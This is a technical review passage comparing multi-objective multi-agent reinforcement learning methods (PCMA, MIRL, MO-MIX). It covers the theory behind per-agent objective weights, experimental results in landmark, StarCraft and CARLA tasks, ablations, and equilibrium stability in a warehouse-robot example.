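Wang and colleagues justify the bonus by working out what happens to the team reward when every agent takes one small gradient step. Let bᵢₖ measure how much progress on agent i's objective k also helps the team. (It is the dot product of two gradients with respect to agent i's policy, one of J and one of the objective.) For a step of size η, the team reward changes by approximately

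η Σᵢ ‖∇ᵢJ‖² + η Σᵢ wᵢ · bᵢ

With N agents and averages w̄ and b̄, the second sum equals

N w̄ · b̄ + Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄) · (bᵢ − b̄)

The last term is positive if agents put extra weight on the objectives where their own progress is especially useful to the team. Wang and colleagues assume that every agent's weights match its contributions in this way to at least some degree κ. The term is then at least κ times the sum of the squared distances between the agents' weights and the average, so the guaranteed improvement grows as the weights become more diverse.

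The theorem's result depends mainly on the assumption. If the weights are mismatched, the last term is negative and the same amount of diversity slows the team down. The formula also shows that, for a single step, each agent does best to put all its weight on the objective with its largest bᵢₖ. If that is the same objective for every agent, identical weights are best.

An exact example in the paper shows the effect of mismatched weights. Each of two agents draws a random number around a mean it can adjust. The team reward is highest when the means are 1/2 and −1/2. Each agent's first objective pulls its mean towards 1, and the second pulls it towards −1.

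| Weights on objective 1 | Means at equilibrium | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (best shared weights) | 1/4 and −1/4 | −1.5625 |
| 3/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and −1/2 | −1.5 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 0 and 0 | −1.75 |
| No individual rewards | 1/2 and −1/2 | −1.5 |

The second and third rows have equally diverse weights, but one does better than the best shared weights and the other does worse. The paper's comparison omits the last row, which follows from the same reward functions. In that row, agents that ignore their individual rewards also reach the best outcome. In this example, shared weights worsen the outcome by pulling both agents towards 0, and well-matched weights only undo this effect. Well-matched weights do help at the start, because the first small step improves the team reward about twice as much as it does with equal weights.

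(An earlier version of the paper had a different example, in which agent-specific weights raised the team's utility by 22% to 1.105. That cannot be right, because neither reward function in the example ever exceeds 0.58.)

The first-order argument also does not account for the benefit of different weights in the warehouse. When both robots patrol half the time, a small change by one robot alone has no effect on the team reward, so every bᵢₖ is zero. Different weights still help because they make robot 1 patrol more and robot 2 less, and the two changes together raise the team reward.

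### What the experiments show

Wang and colleagues compared PCMA with MADDPG and two versions of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. IPPO trains each agent independently, and MAPPO adds a central critic. All three baselines gave every agent fixed, equal weights. The table shows success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | MADDPG | IPPO | MAPPO | PCMA |
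|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents cover two landmarks | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Four predators chase two prey | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Four drones catch a target | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| StarCraft battle, 3m | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft battle, 2s3z | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft battle, 8m | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

PCMA had the best or joint best result in every task, but the landmark task was the only one where its lead over the strongest baseline clearly exceeded the variation between runs. In the 8m battle, for example, MAPPO's standard deviation was 0.16, more than twice PCMA's lead.

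The landmark task also suits PCMA unusually well. Its two objectives are to be close to landmark 1 and close to landmark 2, and the team succeeds when the agents occupy different landmarks. With equal weights, every point on the line between the landmarks has the same weighted reward, so the individual rewards don't lead an agent to either one. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) send one agent to each landmark. The result shows that the planner can find this assignment, but a designer could have chosen it by hand. Wang and colleagues did not test such fixed weights.

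PCMA's results were less favourable in a traffic test in the driving simulator CARLA, where up to ten cars learned what speed to drive through a junction. With cooperative rewards, adding PCMA to the standard algorithm SAC raised the share of cars that completed their route only from 68.6% to 69.6%. With competitive rewards, collisions fell from 32.1% to 23.3%, but throughput also fell, from 1,674 to 1,192 vehicles per hour. The cars' weighted reward improved a lot in both settings. However, this reward depends on the weights assigned to the cars, so the scores are comparable only if both methods used the same weights.

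### Diverse weights or extra parameters

PCMA has a planner and additional critics that MAPPO lacks, so a better score could come from the larger system. Wang and colleagues ran two relevant ablations in the landmark task. One averaged the weights the planners drew and gave every agent the average. This version keeps the extra networks, so they cannot explain any advantage PCMA has over it. The other drew each agent's weights at random, without a planner, to test whether any kind of diversity is enough.

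Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the planner's coordination of the weights rather than to random diversity. They report these ablations only as learning curves, and only for the task where sharing weights is most obviously a handicap. In that task, a moderate diversity bonus sped up early learning, while a large one slowed it. It is unknown whether diversity explains the smaller gains in the other tasks.

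The experiments by Xia and Herrmann separate the two explanations better. They judge a team by one fixed weight vector, but each agent learns with weights of its own. The method, called MIRL, works as follows:

1. A central critic estimates a vector of future team rewards for each joint action.
2. For each agent, the algorithm compares this vector with the average vector the team would get if only that agent drew a new action from its policy. The difference is the agent's contribution to each objective.
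3. The agent's own weights combine these contributions into a single number, which guides the update of its policy.
4. The agents collect new experience with the updated policies, and the algorithm scores it with the team's weights. It then changes each agent's weights in the direction that would have made the update better for the team.

In the static version, each agent has a single weight vector, which adds only two adjustable numbers per agent. In the dynamic version, a small network outputs new weights at every step. The baseline, MO-COMA, calculates contributions the same way but uses the team's weights for every agent. The table gives the average weighted team reward.

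| Task | Team's weights for all | Own weights, static | Own weights, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 39.85 ± 0.08 | 40.02 ± 0.32 | 40.14 ± 0.25 |
| Formation | 45.76 ± 0.20 | 45.85 ± 0.19 | 46.03 ± 0.25 |
| Line | 43.64 ± 0.33 | 43.71 ± 0.26 | 43.74 ± 0.26 |
| Reference | 50.67 ± 0.18 | 50.81 ± 0.14 | 50.85 ± 0.21 |

Teams whose agents each had their own weights scored higher in all four tasks, but by less than 1%, about as much as scores vary between runs. In Line, the agents' weights diverged considerably during training, but the score hardly changed. Agents have little reason to prefer different objectives in these tasks, since every agent has to move into position and save energy. The results therefore fit the first-order argument that diversity helps only when agents differ in where they can contribute most.

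### One weight vector for the whole team

In the older approach, every agent has the same weights. *MO-MIX* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026; first published in a journal in 2023) trains a single system for all team weight vectors. Each agent's network receives the requested weights and estimates a value vector for each of the agent's actions. A mixing network then combines the agents' estimates into team values, separately for each objective. Raising an agent's value for an objective never lowers the team's value for that objective.

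Hu and colleagues tested MO-MIX on three agents that had to stay close to three landmarks but far from each other. MO-MIX reached a hypervolume of 11,081 after 75,000 training episodes. A baseline that trained a separate team for each of 41 weight vectors reached 9,448 after 1,025,000 episodes.

With several objectives, the mixing rule does not guarantee that the agents' individual best actions are together best for the team, although Hu and colleagues state that it has this property. Suppose an agent's two actions have the values (10, 0) and (0, 9), and the weights are equal. The agent picks the first. But if the mixing network doubles the agent's value for the second objective, the actions contribute (10, 0) and (0, 18), and the second action is better for the team.

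The mixing rule also cannot represent the team reward in the warehouse exactly. Patrolling raises the team's reward if the other robot charges and lowers it if the other robot patrols. The rule's output can only rise as each robot's value rises, so it cannot represent both effects.

The three methods differ in what a user can ask for and in what the agents can vary:

| | PCMA | MIRL | MO-MIX |
|---|---|---|---|
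| Judge of the result | One team reward | Team weight vector | Team weight vector |
| Different weights for each agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights that change within an episode | Yes | Dynamic version only | No |
| New team trade-off without retraining | No | No | Yes |

A team with a shared weight vector can still divide the work. With equal weights, one robot patrolling alone is an equilibrium in the warehouse, but the weights don't indicate which robot should patrol. MO-MIX lets its user ask for more coverage today and more energy saving tomorrow, whereas Xia and Herrmann trained a separate team for each of 21 trade-offs.

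### Are the resulting teams stable?

PCMA's goal is defined in terms of Nash equilibria, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the Nash gap. A team with a single owner needs to measure it in two ways. Using each agent's assigned utility would test whether training reached an equilibrium of the game it set up. Using the team reward alone would test whether an agent could still improve that reward by changing its own policy, which is possible even at an equilibrium for the assigned weights. In the example with the two means, neither agent can increase its assigned utility by moving alone from the equal-weight equilibrium, but either could raise the team reward by about 0.02 by doing so.

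Wang and colleagues prove that policies can follow an equilibrium while the weights change. Suppose each update multiplies the policies' distance from the current equilibrium by ρ < 1, and the equilibrium moves by at most C times the change in the weight profile. Then the distance eventually stays below Cδ/(1 − ρ), where δ is the largest change in the profile per update. In the example with the two means, steps of 0.1 give ρ = 0.8 and C ≈ 0.71. If the profile moves by at most 0.01 per update, the policies end up within about 0.04 of the equilibrium.

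The theorem assumes that the equilibrium attracts nearby policies, which is not true of the equilibrium where each warehouse robot patrols half the time. It also assumes that the profile changes slowly, but PCMA draws new weights at every step of an episode.

The result is more fragile if the weights belong to the agents. Suppose different firms own the two robots, and each firm values a patrolled warehouse at 1. If both firms put a weight of 0.4 on coverage, robot 1 patrolling alone is still an equilibrium, so neither firm would gain by deviating if a planner suggested it. But the firms would disagree about whose robot should patrol, since the firm whose robot patrols gets 1.8 and the other gets 2.2.

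If both firms put only 0.1 on coverage, the suggestion fails because Robot 1's firm gets 1.2 if its robot patrols and 1.8 if it stays on its charger, whatever weights the planner assigned to the robot. The other firm gains 1 from the patrol, so it could pay the first firm anything between 0.6 and 1 and leave both better off. Like a toll, this payment changes the agents' rewards but not their weights.
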